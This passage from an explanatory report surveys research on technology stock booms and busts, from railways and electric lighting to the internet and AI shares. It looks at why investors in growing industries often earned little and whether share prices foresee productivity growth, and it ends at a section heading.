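- *Pure plays.* These are companies devoted to the one technology, and the public must be able to buy their shares.
- *A persuasive story.* A dramatic event often helps. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public.
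- *Inexperienced investors.* They are more likely to buy when they can see for themselves that a technology is useful, and to mistake this for knowing how a company will make money from it.

Polyester and the laser had no rousing event or plausible story for investors, and neither went through a boom and bust. The telephone became less likely to have one once the US Supreme Court upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents, because it was then clear who would profit.

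When investors disagree about which company will win a new market, the whole industry can become overvalued. Suppose ten companies are competing for a market that will be worth £100 million to the winner. Each has a group of admirers who give it a 20% chance, so they value it at £20 million. Together the companies are valued at £200 million, twice what the winner will gain. Sceptics could correct this by selling short, but that was difficult and risky with internet shares. Hirano and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Haddad and others that found investors overvalue innovation during booms and attributed this to disagreement.

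Goldfarb and Kirsch's best example is Brush's electric lighting in Cleveland and London. The same technology impressed crowds in both cities. In Cleveland, a small circle of wealthy businessmen financed the companies and mostly kept their shares, which hardly anyone traded. In London, the stock exchange accepted small companies, charged lower commissions than New York's and settled trades only once a fortnight, so people could buy shares they could not afford and hope to sell them before payment was due. Only London had a boom and bust. The technology's risks and prospects were much the same in both cities, so it is hard to explain the difference by them.

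Some of their conclusions are partly true by definition. They call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if it had many new investors and an identifiable story, so both are bound to be more common among bubbles. They also count experienced investors as inexperienced if they are new to a type of asset, which could include almost everyone when a technology is truly new. Under a narrower definition, the British railway boom is a counterexample, since Campbell and Turner found very few naive investors in it.

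Goldfarb and Kirsch settled on their framework before applying it to 30 more recent technologies, including liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery. This is a better test than explaining cases they had already studied. But anyone now judging how persuasive a story was in 1995 already knows which shares later soared, which could bias their judgment.

### Perez's phases

The economist Carlota Perez sees a crash as a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. According to the summary of her scheme in HB Wealth's *Bubbles and Breakthroughs* (2026), an *installation* phase of speculation and building often ends in a spectacular crash, followed by a *deployment* phase in which the technology spreads widely through the economy. She divides installation into irruption and frenzy, and deployment into synergy and maturity, with a turning point between the two phases.

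Carlota Perez argues that as profits in older industries shrink, investors look for something new and fund far more of it than customers yet need. The crash that follows leaves behind cheap infrastructure and prompts governments to regulate finance. Established companies then put the technology to use. This fits Britain's railways after 1850 and the fibre-optic cables that companies bought cheaply after 2001.

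Perez's scheme rests on only five revolutions since 1771, and its dates are flexible. Her turning points last from about two years to fourteen. She puts the railway frenzy in the 1840s, followed by calmer decades, but Britain had another boom of similar size in the 1860s. Alhambra Partners, an investment firm that uses her phases, puts the railroad frenzy between the late 1860s and 1873, which Perez dates as the maturity phase. Electricity also fits the scheme poorly. It belongs to her third revolution, which began in 1875, but its largest gains in American factories came in the 1920s, during the frenzy of the fourth.

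In the early 1980s, Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak raised a more general objection to theories of long economic waves: nobody had shown why major innovations should arrive in regular clusters, or why their effects should follow a repeating timetable. Perez's phases may describe past booms well, but an investor in 1927 or 1998 who accepted them would not have known when the frenzy would end.

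### Does a sharp rise predict a crash?

If investors were wildly overpaying, selling after prices have soared should make money. Fama has long maintained that nobody has shown that it does. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested the idea on American industries of all kinds since the 1920s. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points.

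In 21 of these cases, the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years. In the other 19 they did not, and some kept rising, so the average return after a run-up was not unusually low. Selling was a poor strategy even before many of the crashes, because prices in the 21 cases rose another 30% on average, over about six months, before peaking.

Crashes were more likely after larger run-ups. The chance was about 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points and about 80% for those that had beaten it by 150. Greenwood and colleagues also found that crashes and low returns were easier to forecast from other signs, including volatile prices, accelerating gains and companies issuing many new shares.

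The average returns are consistent with both Fama's position and Pástor and Veronesi's model, in which the price at the peak is fair. The other signs suggest overpricing, because companies have good reason to issue shares when investors are paying too much for them. But the sample of 40 cases is small, especially as several belonged to the same market-wide booms, and a researcher who tries enough signs will find some that would have worked by chance.

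Deutsche Bank applied a similar approach in late 2026 to 19 technologies from the past two centuries, including railways, electricity and semiconductors. 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, lists five warning signs:

- Shares in the leading companies have doubled in two years.
- They have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50% over the same period.
- Share prices are more than 1.5 times their 20-year average relative to long-run earnings.
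- The largest of these companies have pulled ahead of the rest by 25% in two years.
- The number of leading companies has doubled in three years.

The bank counts three of the signs for AI. In past cycles with three signs, the median fall from peak to trough was 67%. The analysts say a large fall has been more likely when more signs were present. Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, quotes their caution that history does not necessarily point to an imminent crash. They found that past shake-outs usually had an outside trigger, such as a recession or a shortage of finance.

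Someone who bought when the warning signs appeared would not necessarily have lost money in a 67% fall from the peak. If prices had tripled between the signs and the peak, the fall would only have returned them to about where they were. Only some of the 19 technologies can have shown three signs, so the median may come from a handful of cases.

The bank's figures on timing are more useful for comparing the explanations. Among general-purpose information technologies, shares typically stopped outperforming the market about 5.4 years after the technology's launch. Over the second five years, the median loss was half of the shares' relative gains. This pattern is consistent with any explanation in which investors price in most of the benefits early, whether correctly or not. The timing would not fit electricity, which took forty years to produce its gains in factories.

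### How often booms end in busts

*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) summarises a much larger count by Gildea, covering nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. About 200 of them had a boom in physical building, and three in four of these booms ended in a bust. The busts included British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Share prices in the busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

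That median covers only the booms that ended in a bust. If prices fell less in the others, about three eighths of all the building booms led to a fall of more than 58%. This is still a high rate, but quoting "three in four" and "58%" together makes it seem higher.

*The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* mentions another count, in which 37 of 51 innovations from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries led to bubbles. These numbers match *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, a 2018 study of the companies that introduced major innovations. The study also found that these companies' shares beat the market over the whole episode, from the start of the boom to the end of the bust. Investors who bought early and held through the bust therefore did well on average, but those who bought near the peak did not.

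| Starting group | Outcome counted | Share with that outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gildea's technologies (nearly 800) | Building boom followed by a bust | about 19% |
| Gildea's building booms (about 200) | Bust | about 75% |
| Major innovations (51) | Bubble | 73% |
| Sharp industry run-ups since the 1920s (40) | Fall of at least 40% within two years | 53% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting group. An investor who hears of a new technology should start from something like the first row, while one who sees companies borrowing heavily to build it is closer to the second.

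### Which technologies get counted

Researchers who choose technologies from financial history will easily find railways and radio, because people wrote books about the crashes, but they are likely to miss a technology whose shares rose steadily for thirty years. Their figures will therefore make busts look more common than they were. Goldfarb and Kirsch largely avoided this bias by choosing technologies for their economic importance.

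Choosing only important technologies also leaves out those that excited investors and came to nothing, such as airships, which lost their appeal after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Deutsche Bank chose its 19 technologies because they became widespread, so its list cannot show how often investors bid up the shares of technologies that failed. If they did so often, they were worse at recognising transformative technologies than a list of successes suggests.

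Goldfarb and Kirsch found no comprehensive database of share prices for the years when many of the technologies they studied were new. Companies that failed before any newspaper regularly quoted their share prices are the most likely to be missing from the records, which would make the average loss look smaller than it was.

A fairer count would include every company that raised money from the public in a given year and follow each one to its end, as Kennedy and Delargy did for the British electrical companies of 1882.

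## Whether prices identified the companies that won

Following every company to its end also matters when judging the common complaint that markets underprice eventual winners. The usual evidence is Amazon, which described itself as an online bookshop with more than 2.5 million titles when it announced its flotation (Amazon, 1997). It sold 3 million shares at $18 each, raising about $54 million at a valuation of about $440 million, according to Fortune (2017).

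| Date | Amazon share price | Multiple of flotation price |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1997 (flotation) | $0.075 | 1 |
| December 1999 (peak) | $5.33 | 71 |
| October 2001 (low) | $0.30 | 4 |
| 29 December 2025 | $232.07 | 3,094 |

These prices are adjusted for Amazon's four share splits since 1997, and the last price comes from GOBankingRates' *A $500 Investment in Amazon's IPO Would Be Worth This Today*. The shares lost about 95% between December 1999 and October 2001, and Fox Business' *Amazon's IPO at 20* records another fall of 64% in 2008. The business kept growing during the first collapse. *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* (Bezos, 2001) reported that sales had risen from $1.64 billion to $2.76 billion in a year, while the shares had fallen by more than 80%.

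Someone who bought Amazon shares at their 1999 peak waited about ten years to break even, but by the end of 2025 had earned roughly 16% a year, well ahead of the market. In hindsight, the shares were too cheap even at the height of the boom, which is a reason to be suspicious of judging prices by hindsight.

Shares in other winners performed very differently. In September 2002, investors valued Apple at about $5 billion, although it held more than $4 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its shares had risen about a thousandfold by the end of 2025. Google went public in August 2004 at a value of about $23 billion, and its shares have since risen more than a hundredfold. Microsoft's share price, however, was almost the same at the end of 2012 as at the end of 2002, although its yearly profits had doubled.

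Investors in 2002 knew that Microsoft was a winner and had already paid for much of its later growth. A list of the best-performing shares leaves out cases like this because it contains only companies that did much better than their prices implied. Such a list will always make markets look bad at identifying winners.

### One hundred firms

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of becoming worth £100 and will otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring discounting, each firm is worth £1. If one succeeds, it will look underpriced in hindsight and the other 99 will look overpriced. But someone who bought all 100 would have paid £100 and got £100 back, so the prices weren't wrong.

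The fair test is the return on the whole group, bought on a date fixed in advance, but even this is weak when success is rare. If one success is expected on average in a large group, and firms succeed or fail independently, there is a 37% chance that none succeeds and a 26% chance that at least two do. The group could lose everything, or double in value, even if every price was fair.

The same arithmetic applies to Amazon. Suppose investors wanted a return of 12% a year and thought Amazon would either do as well as it did by the end of 2025 or become worthless.

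| Date of purchase | Multiple needed for 12% a year | Actual multiple | Chance of success that makes the price fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 26 | 3,094 | 0.8% |
| December 1999 | 19 | 44 | 44% |
| October 2001 | 16 | about 775 | 2% |

Amazon's flotation price was fair if the company had about one chance in 120 of succeeding as it did. It is hard to call those odds too low. In Amazon's shareholder letter for 2020, Bezos wrote that its subscription service, its marketplace for other sellers and its cloud-computing business "weren't even ideas" in 1997. Nobody then could have reliably estimated the chance that a bookshop would invent them.

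The 2001 price is harder to defend. Amazon had sales of about $3 billion a year by then, and a more modest success would also have been worth something, so the true break-even chance was below 2%. But the company was losing money and owed about $2 billion, and many of its competitors had already gone bankrupt.

### Why a few companies account for all the gains

The American stock market as a whole shows a pattern like that of the 100 firms. *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) measures how much more wealth shareholders gained than they would have earned from one-month Treasury bills, which are very safe short-term loans to the US government. The about 25,300 companies with listed shares between 1926 and 2016 together created nearly $35 trillion of this extra wealth. The best 1,092 companies, just over 4%, account for all of it. When Bessembinder rounded each share's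 lifetime return to the nearest 5%, the most common result was a loss of 100%.

It would be easy to conclude that the other 96% earned their owners nothing. Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, extends the data to 2025 and gives a fuller breakdown:

- 59% of companies did worse than Treasury bills, which cost their shareholders $10.7 trillion.
- 37% did better, by just enough in total to cancel those losses.
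- The remaining 3.7% account for the whole net gain of $91 trillion.

Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon accounted for 21% of the total. But the stock with the highest return over the century was Altria, a tobacco company, which earned 16.5% a year.

Compounding would concentrate gains in a few companies even if every price were fair. In Bessembinder's simplest example, a share is equally likely to rise or fall by 20% in each period. After two periods, a quarter of such shares are up 44%, half are down 4% and a quarter are down 36%. The average return is zero, but three quarters of the shares have lost money.

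He also simulates shares that return 0.5% a month on average, with a monthly standard deviation of 20%, slightly more than the 18% he finds for actual shares. After ten years the average gain is 82%, but the median share has lost 85%. The simulation includes no pricing mistakes, so the 4% figure is evidence that outcomes differ enormously between companies, but not that markets underprice the best ones.

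If investors were slow to recognise winners, shares that had already risen a lot should keep beating the market. Bessembinder (2021) studied American shares that multiplied at least fivefold between 1973 and 2020. About 30% of them went on to reach 25 times their starting value, and 10% reached 125 times. On average, though, shares did little or no better than the market after reaching these multiples.

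Bessembinder also tried to predict each decade's best shares from company accounts and past returns. These explained less than 2% of the variation in the next decade's performance, according to LeCompte's *Behaviors and Characteristics of Top Stocks*. An investor who understood a technology unusually well might have done better, since such knowledge does not appear in accounts.

### Groups bought before, at and after the peak

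The finance professor Jay Ritter keeps records of American IPOs, which can be used to follow all the companies that went public in a given year. The figures below, from *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025), cover all industries and are based on buying at the end of the first day of trading and holding for three years.

| Year of flotation | Companies | Average return | Difference from the market (points) |
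|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 677 | 25.2% | −56.8 |
| 1997 | 474 | 58.3% | −2.0 |
| 1998 | 283 | 22.9% | +5.1 |
| 1999 | 476 | −47.6% | −32.5 |
| 2000 | 380 | −60.1% | −30.9 |
| 2001 | 80 | 18.0% | +14.6 |
| 2002 | 66 | 68.6% | +39.0 |

Yahoo went public in April 1996 and rose by almost 3,600% in the three years after its first day of trading, but the average company that went public that year trailed the market by 57 percentage points. Companies that went public in 1997, as Amazon did, roughly matched the market.

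The results for 2001 and 2002 are weak evidence that investors became too pessimistic after the crash, because small, cheap shares in general did well in those years. When Ritter compares each new company with an older one of similar size and price relative to book value, the 2002 companies have no advantage and the 2001 companies do worse by 28 points.

Three years is too short to judge a company like Amazon. In *Should You Buy and Hold an Artificial Intelligence Portfolio?*, Rekenthaler tested a much longer period by putting equal sums into 23 internet shares in March 1999, a year before the peak, and holding them until February 2024. When another company bought one of the 23 companies, he moved the money into an index of the whole American market. The portfolio beat inflation but did worse than the market, even though it contained Amazon.

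Rekenthaler calculated returns for 35 internet shares, including some that floated after March 1999. Twenty-five of them (71%) lost money, compared with about half of all American shares. Only Amazon, VeriSign, eBay and Priceline beat the market.

This suggests that internet shares were already too expensive as a group in early 1999, although a second company as successful as Amazon would have reversed the result. Rekenthaler took his companies from a list published in January 2001. That list would have left out companies that had already failed, which raises the portfolio's measured return, and companies that had been acquired at boom prices, which lowers it.

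Established companies were somewhat better investments. Fortune (2024) tracked the ten largest American companies of 2000 until February 2024. Eight trailed the S&P 500. Microsoft returned 29 times the original investment and Walmart 11 times, which raised the group's return to 7% a year, compared with 8% for the index.

### Winners that investors could not buy

Rekenthaler found that only two of the ten largest companies in the Dow Jones Internet Index in 2024 had traded publicly 25 years earlier. Google was private throughout the boom. Facebook was founded in 2004 and floated in 2012 at about $104 billion, more than 200 times Amazon's value at flotation. Its shares have risen many times over since then, but stock market investors missed the growth before its flotation. Early investors in cars had missed Ford in the same way.

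In an interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Eugene Fama recalled calculating how many companies as successful as Microsoft it would have taken to justify the value of all internet shares in 2000. His answer was "something like 1.4", and he thought investors could reasonably have hoped for that many (Clement 2007, *Interview with Eugene Fama*).

Microsoft was worth about $500 billion in March 2000, so 1.4 Microsofts would be about $700 billion. Amazon was worth about $2.5 trillion at the end of 2025, but only about $210 billion when discounted back to March 2000 at 10% a year. The internet produced other companies on this scale, notably Google and Facebook, but people who bought every listed internet share in 2000 owned neither. Investors could have been right about how many giants the internet would create and still have paid too much for the companies on sale.

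Companies now tend to stay private for longer. The rocket company SpaceX, for example, floated in June 2026 after 24 years as a private company (Lefkovitz, 2026, *Can You Identify Winning Stocks in Advance?*). Public share prices therefore contain less information than they did in 1997 about which young companies investors favour.

### Where prices do look too low

Underpricing is clearest when companies first sell their shares to the public. Ritter's data include 3,320 technology companies that went public between 1980 and 2023. Investors who paid the offer price beat the market by 16 percentage points over three years, while those who bought at the end of the first day trailed it by 13. The difference comes from the first day, when the shares rose by 31% on average. But companies and their banks set the offer price, and the banks usually decide who can buy at it, so this underpricing is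 not an error in stock market prices.

Some evidence also suggests that the market underpriced large technology companies after the crash. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn't equate with bubbles* (2026) summarises a study by Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, which finds that even someone who invested in American technology shares in March 2000 would have beaten the market by the end of 2025. Unlike Rekenthaler's fixed portfolio, the study's portfolio adds new companies such as Google once they are listed, so an investor could have followed it without knowing which companies would win.

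Few people expected the giants to do so well. In 2018, the investment manager Rob Arnott and two colleagues pointed out that most companies that had ranked among the world's ten most valuable had underperformed over the following decade. Bloomberg's *Today's Tech Winners Likely to Be Tomorrow's Losers, Arnott Says* (2018) reported their conclusion that the leading technology shares were probably a poor long-term investment. Bessembinder told Lefkovitz that the largest companies have instead earned abnormally high returns for about a dozen years, which they had not done in earlier decades. This is still one run of good results from a few companies, and it depends on their prices at the end of 2025 being justified.

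In 2002, investors valued Apple at only about $1 billion more than its cash, which probably makes it the most tempting single example of a winner they missed. But that year they also valued Gateway, another American computer maker, at roughly the amount of its cash, and Acer bought Gateway in 2007 for $710 million, less than its market value in 2002.

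## Why investors in growing industries often earned little

An investor who bought every company in a growing industry did not have to pick winners but could still do badly. Airlines took almost all of the American railroads' long-distance passengers. Yet by the end of 2014, a dollar invested in railroad shares in 1934 was worth nearly nine times as much as a dollar invested in airline shares, according to Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's yearbook for Credit Suisse (2015).

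### Competition

When one airline buys more efficient planes, its rivals soon buy them too, and fares fall. The economist William Nordhaus estimated what share of the gains from innovation American companies keep. When a new process cuts the cost of making a product from £100 to £90, the producer keeps the full £10 if the price stays the same, but only £1 if the price falls by £9. So if innovators keep much of these gains, profits should rise noticeably when productivity does.

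Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, models this reasoning mathematically and applies the model to American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. He finds that customers received nearly all the gains from innovation. In a 2004 version of the work, he put the innovators' share at about 2%. They captured roughly 7% of the gains at first, and competition reduced that share by about 20% a year.

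Suppose an invention saves £100 a year forever. The inventor earns £7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that. Discounted at 9%, the inventor's profits are worth £24 and the total savings are worth £1,111.

Nordhaus blames the internet boom on what he calls the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold may expect to get rich at today's gold price, but the price will fall once other people learn how.

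A company that keeps 2% of the gains could still have made a good investment. If the invention above cost £10 to develop, profits worth £24 are an excellent return. Nordhaus also counts all productivity growth, including improvements that no company could have owned. His estimate explains why shareholders gained far less than society did, but not why some of them lost money.

### Dilution

A growing industry usually needs more capital than its profits can supply, so its companies issue new shares. This *dilutes* the existing shares, so each one has a claim to a smaller fraction of the industry's profits.

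| | Start | Twenty years later | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value of the industry | £1 billion | £10 billion | 10 |
| Shares outstanding | 100 million | 600 million | 6 |
| Price of one share | £10 | £16.67 | 1.67 |

The industry's value grows by 12.2% a year, but someone who holds a share throughout gains only 2.6% a year, plus any dividends.

Issuing shares does not in itself make existing shareholders poorer. If the companies sold the 500 million new shares for £15 each on average, investors paid in £7.5 billion, which accounts for most of the industry's £9 billion rise in value. Existing shareholders lose if the companies sell the new shares too cheaply or earn too little on the money. If new companies issue the shares, existing shareholders get none of those companies' profits and face more competition.

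Crossing Wall Street's *The Future for Investors Is Bright* reports that American financial companies grew from 1% of the S&P 500's value in 1957 to over 20%, yet their shares did worse than the index. Much of the increase came from adding companies to the index, including 40 financial institutions in 1976 alone.

Dilution also helps explain why share prices can lag far behind a whole economy. Ritter (2005), in *Economic growth and equity returns*, cites figures showing that, after inflation, the American economy grew by 3.9% a year from 1871 to 2001 while dividends per share grew by 1.1%. At those rates, the economy became more than a hundred times larger and dividends per share about four times larger.

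### Overbuilding and obsolescence

Companies also waste some of the capital they raise. Overbuilding cut British railway dividends in the late 1840s and left most American optical fibre unused in 2001. New equipment can make older equipment obsolete before it has paid for itself. A machine that costs £100 and earns £20 a year for ten years returns about 15% a year. If a better machine replaces it after six years, the return drops to 5.5%, and if that happens after four years, the owner recovers only £80 of the original £100.

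An index of British canal shares rose by 140% between 1816 and 1824, then fell by over 70% in the quarter century after the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825. The index excludes dividends, which would have reduced investors' losses.

Ritter's figures suggest that American companies also reinvested their profits poorly. In the twentieth century, their yearly profits averaged just under 7% of their share prices, and their dividends about 4.5%. If the remaining 2.5% had earned the same rate of return as their existing capital, real dividends per share would have grown by about 2.5% a year, but they grew by only 0.6%.

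Some of this gap comes from changes in which companies the index includes. When a young company that pays no dividend replaces an old one that pays a large dividend, the index's average dividend falls even if no company has cut its payments. Ritter is unsure how much this matters over a century, but he names railroads, steel, cars and airlines as industries in which reinvested profits earned little.

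### Limits on successful networks

Customers of a successful railway or electricity supplier often have no good alternative, so governments tend to limit what these companies can charge. Suppose investors think a new railway is equally likely to earn 20% a year or nothing, for an average of 10%. If a regulator caps the return at 10%, the average drops to 5%, because nobody compensates the owners of railways that fail.

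In 1906, the US Congress gave a federal commission the power to set maximum railroad rates, and in 1980 it relaxed the controls. The Credit Suisse yearbook lists deregulation among the reasons why railroad shares recovered after the 1970s. Britain went further and nationalised its railways, coal mines and electricity suppliers after the Second World War. Railway shareholders received government-backed bonds for their shares, and inflation then eroded the value of the bonds' fixed payments.

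### Prices that already assumed success

Competition, dilution, overbuilding and regulation all reduce the profits that reach each share. But if investors foresee this, they will pay less for the shares and still earn a normal return. A poor return means the starting price was too high for the profits that followed, or investors later demanded a higher return for the risk.

Over long periods, a share's return is roughly its dividend yield plus the growth of its dividends, so a cheap share in a slow-growing company can do better than an expensive one in a fast-growing company. Jeremy Siegel's *The Future for Investors* (2005) compares IBM with Standard Oil of New Jersey from 1950 to 2003. IBM's profits per share grew by about 11% a year and Standard Oil's by 7.5%. But Standard Oil's shareholders earned 14.4% a year and IBM's earned 13.8%, because Standard Oil's shares were much cheaper and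 yielded about 5% in dividends, compared with 2% for IBM.

*Long-Term Returns on the Original S&P 500 Companies* (Siegel and Schwartz, 2006) finds the same pattern in a much larger group, the 500 companies that were in the index when it began in March 1957. By 2003, the index had added 917 newer companies, but an investor who had kept the original 500 would have earned about half a percentage point a year more than the updated index, with less risk. The original companies beat the newcomers in nine of ten sectors.

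Companies usually join the S&P 500 after their shares have risen a lot, so their later returns may reflect the bad timing of their addition more than a general weakness of new companies. Morningstar's *The S&P 500 Bump That Doesn’t Last* describes a recent study in which companies added to the index did worse than comparable companies that never joined.

British data grouped by how long shares have been listed on the stock market avoid this problem. From 1980 to 2014, £1 kept in shares listed for three years or less grew to £20, or about 9% a year. Kept in shares listed for more than twenty years, it grew to £61, or 12.5% a year.

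The Credit Suisse yearbook also reports that between 1900 and 2014, in both Britain and the United States, industries whose shares were expensive relative to dividends or book value earned less over the following year than cheap industries did. The cheap industries were not noticeably riskier by the usual measures. Recent price rises, by contrast, tended to precede higher returns. London Business School's *Established industries often beat new technology* (2015) reports that the previous year's best-performing American industries went on to beat the worst by 6.1 percentage points a year.

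A boom can even hurt people who bought before it started. Ritter gives the example of a share that costs $10 and pays a $1 dividend each year. If the price never changes, an investor who reinvests the dividends earns 10% a year. If the price instead rises to $100 after one year and falls back to $10 after two, the first dividend buys only a hundredth of a share instead of a tenth, and the investor earns only about 5.4% a year over the two years.

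### Fast-growing countries

Faster economic growth has not reliably brought shareholders higher returns. Ritter compared growth in GDP per person with share returns in 16 countries from 1900 to 2002, both adjusted for inflation, and found a correlation of −0.37. Shares returned 4.1% a year in Japan, which grew fastest at 2.9% a year, and 6.7% in South Africa, which grew slowest at 0.9%.

Later researchers repeated the test with more countries and years. Alpha Architect's *Is Economic Growth Good for Investors?* (2014) reports Ritter's own update. *What Matters More for Emerging Markets Investors* (Hsu, Ritter and colleagues, 2022) has the newest figures.

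| Source | Countries | Years | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ritter | 16, mostly rich | 1900–2002 | −0.37 |
| Alpha Architect | Developed | 1900–2011 | −0.39 |
| Alpha Architect | Emerging | 1988–2011 | −0.41 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 21 developed | 1900–2019 | −0.31 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 15 emerging | 1988–2019 | +0.19 |

Morningstar's *Is Economic Growth Bad for Investors?* adds a weak negative correlation for 41 countries from 1988 to 2015.

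These results do not show that growth is bad for shareholders. With 16 countries, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.37 would appear by chance about one time in six. Several countries with poor returns also lost wars, which ruined shareholders but did not stop their economies from catching up afterwards.

The result for emerging markets depends heavily on China. Ritter used an index made up largely of Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong, which lost money on average. Hsu and colleagues used shares listed on the mainland, which returned 4.4% a year from 1993, and switching to these is enough to change the sign of the correlation. But 4.4% is still a modest return for one of the fastest-growing economies in history.

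Hsu and colleagues find that share returns are more closely related to growth in profits per share, with a correlation of 0.54 in emerging markets. This fits the dilution explanation. They recommend using profits per share to predict returns, but they measure both over the same years, so an investor would have had to forecast the profits first.

Share returns and growth do rise and fall together within a country. In a CFA Institute analysis, American share returns since 1900 have mostly moved with the following year's economic growth. This shows investors can anticipate recessions and recoveries, which is much easier than foreseeing which country will grow faster over a century.

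### Industries that rewarded investors

Investors in some growing industries did very well. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that American technology shares returned 14.1% a year over the 29 years to the end of 2025, compared with 10.0% for the whole market. Most of this lead is recent. Over the 20 years to the end of 2014, technology shares returned 10.5% a year and the market 9.9%.

Ritter adds that shareholders in IBM and the drug company Merck also did well. He argues that companies earn unusually high profits only if something keeps competitors out and employees do not take the gains as higher pay. Patents protect drug companies, and software companies can keep customers who would find it costly to switch. In his history of investment in new technologies, which the Credit Suisse yearbook summarises, Alasdair Nairn similarly finds that companies with lasting profits tended to have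 some protection from competition. Founders and early backers often did better than people who bought shares on the stock market.

Protection from competition has little to do with new technology or even growth. Of the 15 American industries with share records back to 1900, tobacco returned the most, 14.6% a year to the end of 2014, while the market returned 9.6%. In Britain, makers of alcoholic drinks did best. Dimson suggests that some investors avoid such companies on ethical grounds, which keeps their shares cheap and raises buyers' returns.

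Declining industries were not generally a good investment, though. Ten of the 15 American industries did worse than the market, including coal, steel and textiles. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) notes that railroad shares beat the market, even though railroads shrank from 63% of the American stock market's value in 1900 to less than 1%. But railroad shares trailed the market badly until the early 1970s, and someone who sold in 1970, when the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt, would have concluded that they were a poor investment.

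Owning the whole market often worked well too, because most industries eventually use a general-purpose technology. Harry Mamaysky finds in Advisor Perspectives that American, British and German shares returned between 6.1% and 7.4% a year from 1875 to 1899, the first decades of electricity and cheap steel.

### Morck's case for booms

Investors' losses may even benefit the economy when the lost money paid for research. *Kindleberger Cycles* (Morck, 2021) reports that companies earn 10% to 15% a year on their research spending, while society earns well over 40%, because other companies copy and build on the results. A company that needs to earn 10% will reject a project that would earn it only 5%, even if society would earn 40%. Companies therefore do much less research than would be best for everyone.

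Morck argues that booms help correct this. Excited investors pay for projects that a careful company would reject, and the technology remains after they lose their money in the crash. He cites evidence that research spending rises more than other investment during booms, and that the innovations financed in the 1920s and 1990s were unusually important.

The returns Morck reports imply that companies keep between an eighth and three eighths of what their research is worth to society, far more than Nordhaus's 2%. Nordhaus's figure is probably lower because he counts all productivity growth, not only the part that comes from company research.

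Booms also have costs, especially when people borrow to take part. Morck cites estimates that financial crises reduce long-run GDP by 2% to 10%. He also cites a model by the economist Kevin Lansing, in which a technology boom is worth its costs if the technology's social return is more than 2.5 times its private return. If the private return is 15%, a social return of 40% is just above this threshold, and estimates of 60% to 80% are well above it.

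But these are average returns on research, and much of the money in past booms paid for construction. Other companies could learn little from a third parallel railroad across the plains or from fibre that nobody used. The benefits of research to others also vary widely by industry. One study that Morck cites estimated that the social return in pharmaceuticals was at least 90 percentage points above the private return, but found little or no difference in general machinery. His argument is more convincing for the software and research that the internet boom financed than for its surplus cables.

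### What returns and industry values reveal

Low returns are poor evidence that investors doubted a technology. Doubt keeps share prices low, so people who buy while others doubt the technology earn high returns if it succeeds. If everyone correctly foresees the success and its profits, investors earn only a normal return. Low returns more often occur because investors were overconfident, or because they forecast the technology correctly but misjudged competition, costs or new share issues. For example, people who bought British railway shares in 1845 or RCA shares in 1929 were confident in railways and radio but earned poor returns.

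The value of a whole industry can make investors' gains look larger than they were. Information technology and pharmaceutical companies grew from none of the American stock market in 1900 to 34% of it at the end of 2000. That increase includes all the money shareholders paid in along the way, so it greatly overstates their gains.

Later share issues cannot distort companies' market value on a single day, but that value still reflects the profits investors expect the companies to keep, rather than their technology's effect on economic growth. Tobacco companies are valuable, although nobody expects cigarettes to speed up economic growth. A technology that doubled the growth rate might add very little to the value of the companies that made it if anyone could copy it.

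## The whole stock market as a predictor of productivity growth

When a technology is easy to copy, much of the benefit goes to the people and companies that use it. Many of those companies are publicly traded, so an index of the whole market might rise before productivity growth speeds up, even if investors misprice the firms that sell the technology.

### Share prices that rise before productivity

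Beaudry and Portier (2006), in *Stock Prices, News, and Economic Fluctuations*, looked for this pattern in the United States. A simple correlation would not reveal foresight, because share prices and productivity both rise in ordinary booms. Beaudry and Portier therefore isolated share-price movements that were unrelated to current productivity, using quarterly data from 1948 to 2000:

1. They predicted share prices and productivity from the previous five quarters of both. The prediction errors are the surprises.
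2. They removed the part of each share-price surprise that usually accompanies a productivity surprise in the same quarter.
3. They tracked what happened to productivity after the remainder was positive or negative.

Suppose share prices rise 8% more than predicted in a quarter when productivity is 0.5% higher than predicted. If a productivity surprise of that size usually comes with a 2% rise in share prices, the other 6% might reflect news about the future.

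Productivity rose after positive remainders and stayed higher. Beaudry and Portier also worked backwards from productivity, isolating whatever changed it permanently. The correlation between these permanent changes and the share-price remainders was 0.97. The two would be unrelated if new technology usually took investors by surprise.

The delay between a rise in share prices and a rise in productivity depends on how Beaudry and Portier measure productivity. In a boom, companies run their machines for longer and employees work harder, which raises simple measures of productivity even if technology hasn't improved. When they corrected for this, they found that productivity began to improve only three or four years after share prices rose, while consumption and investment increased in the meantime. They estimated that news about future productivity causes about half of the economy's ups and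 downs.

Three or four years is short compared with the forty years electricity took to transform factories. Foresight is also only one possible explanation. If booms fund research, as Morck argues, productivity will rise some years after share prices even if investors had no idea which inventions would work.

### Challenges to the finding

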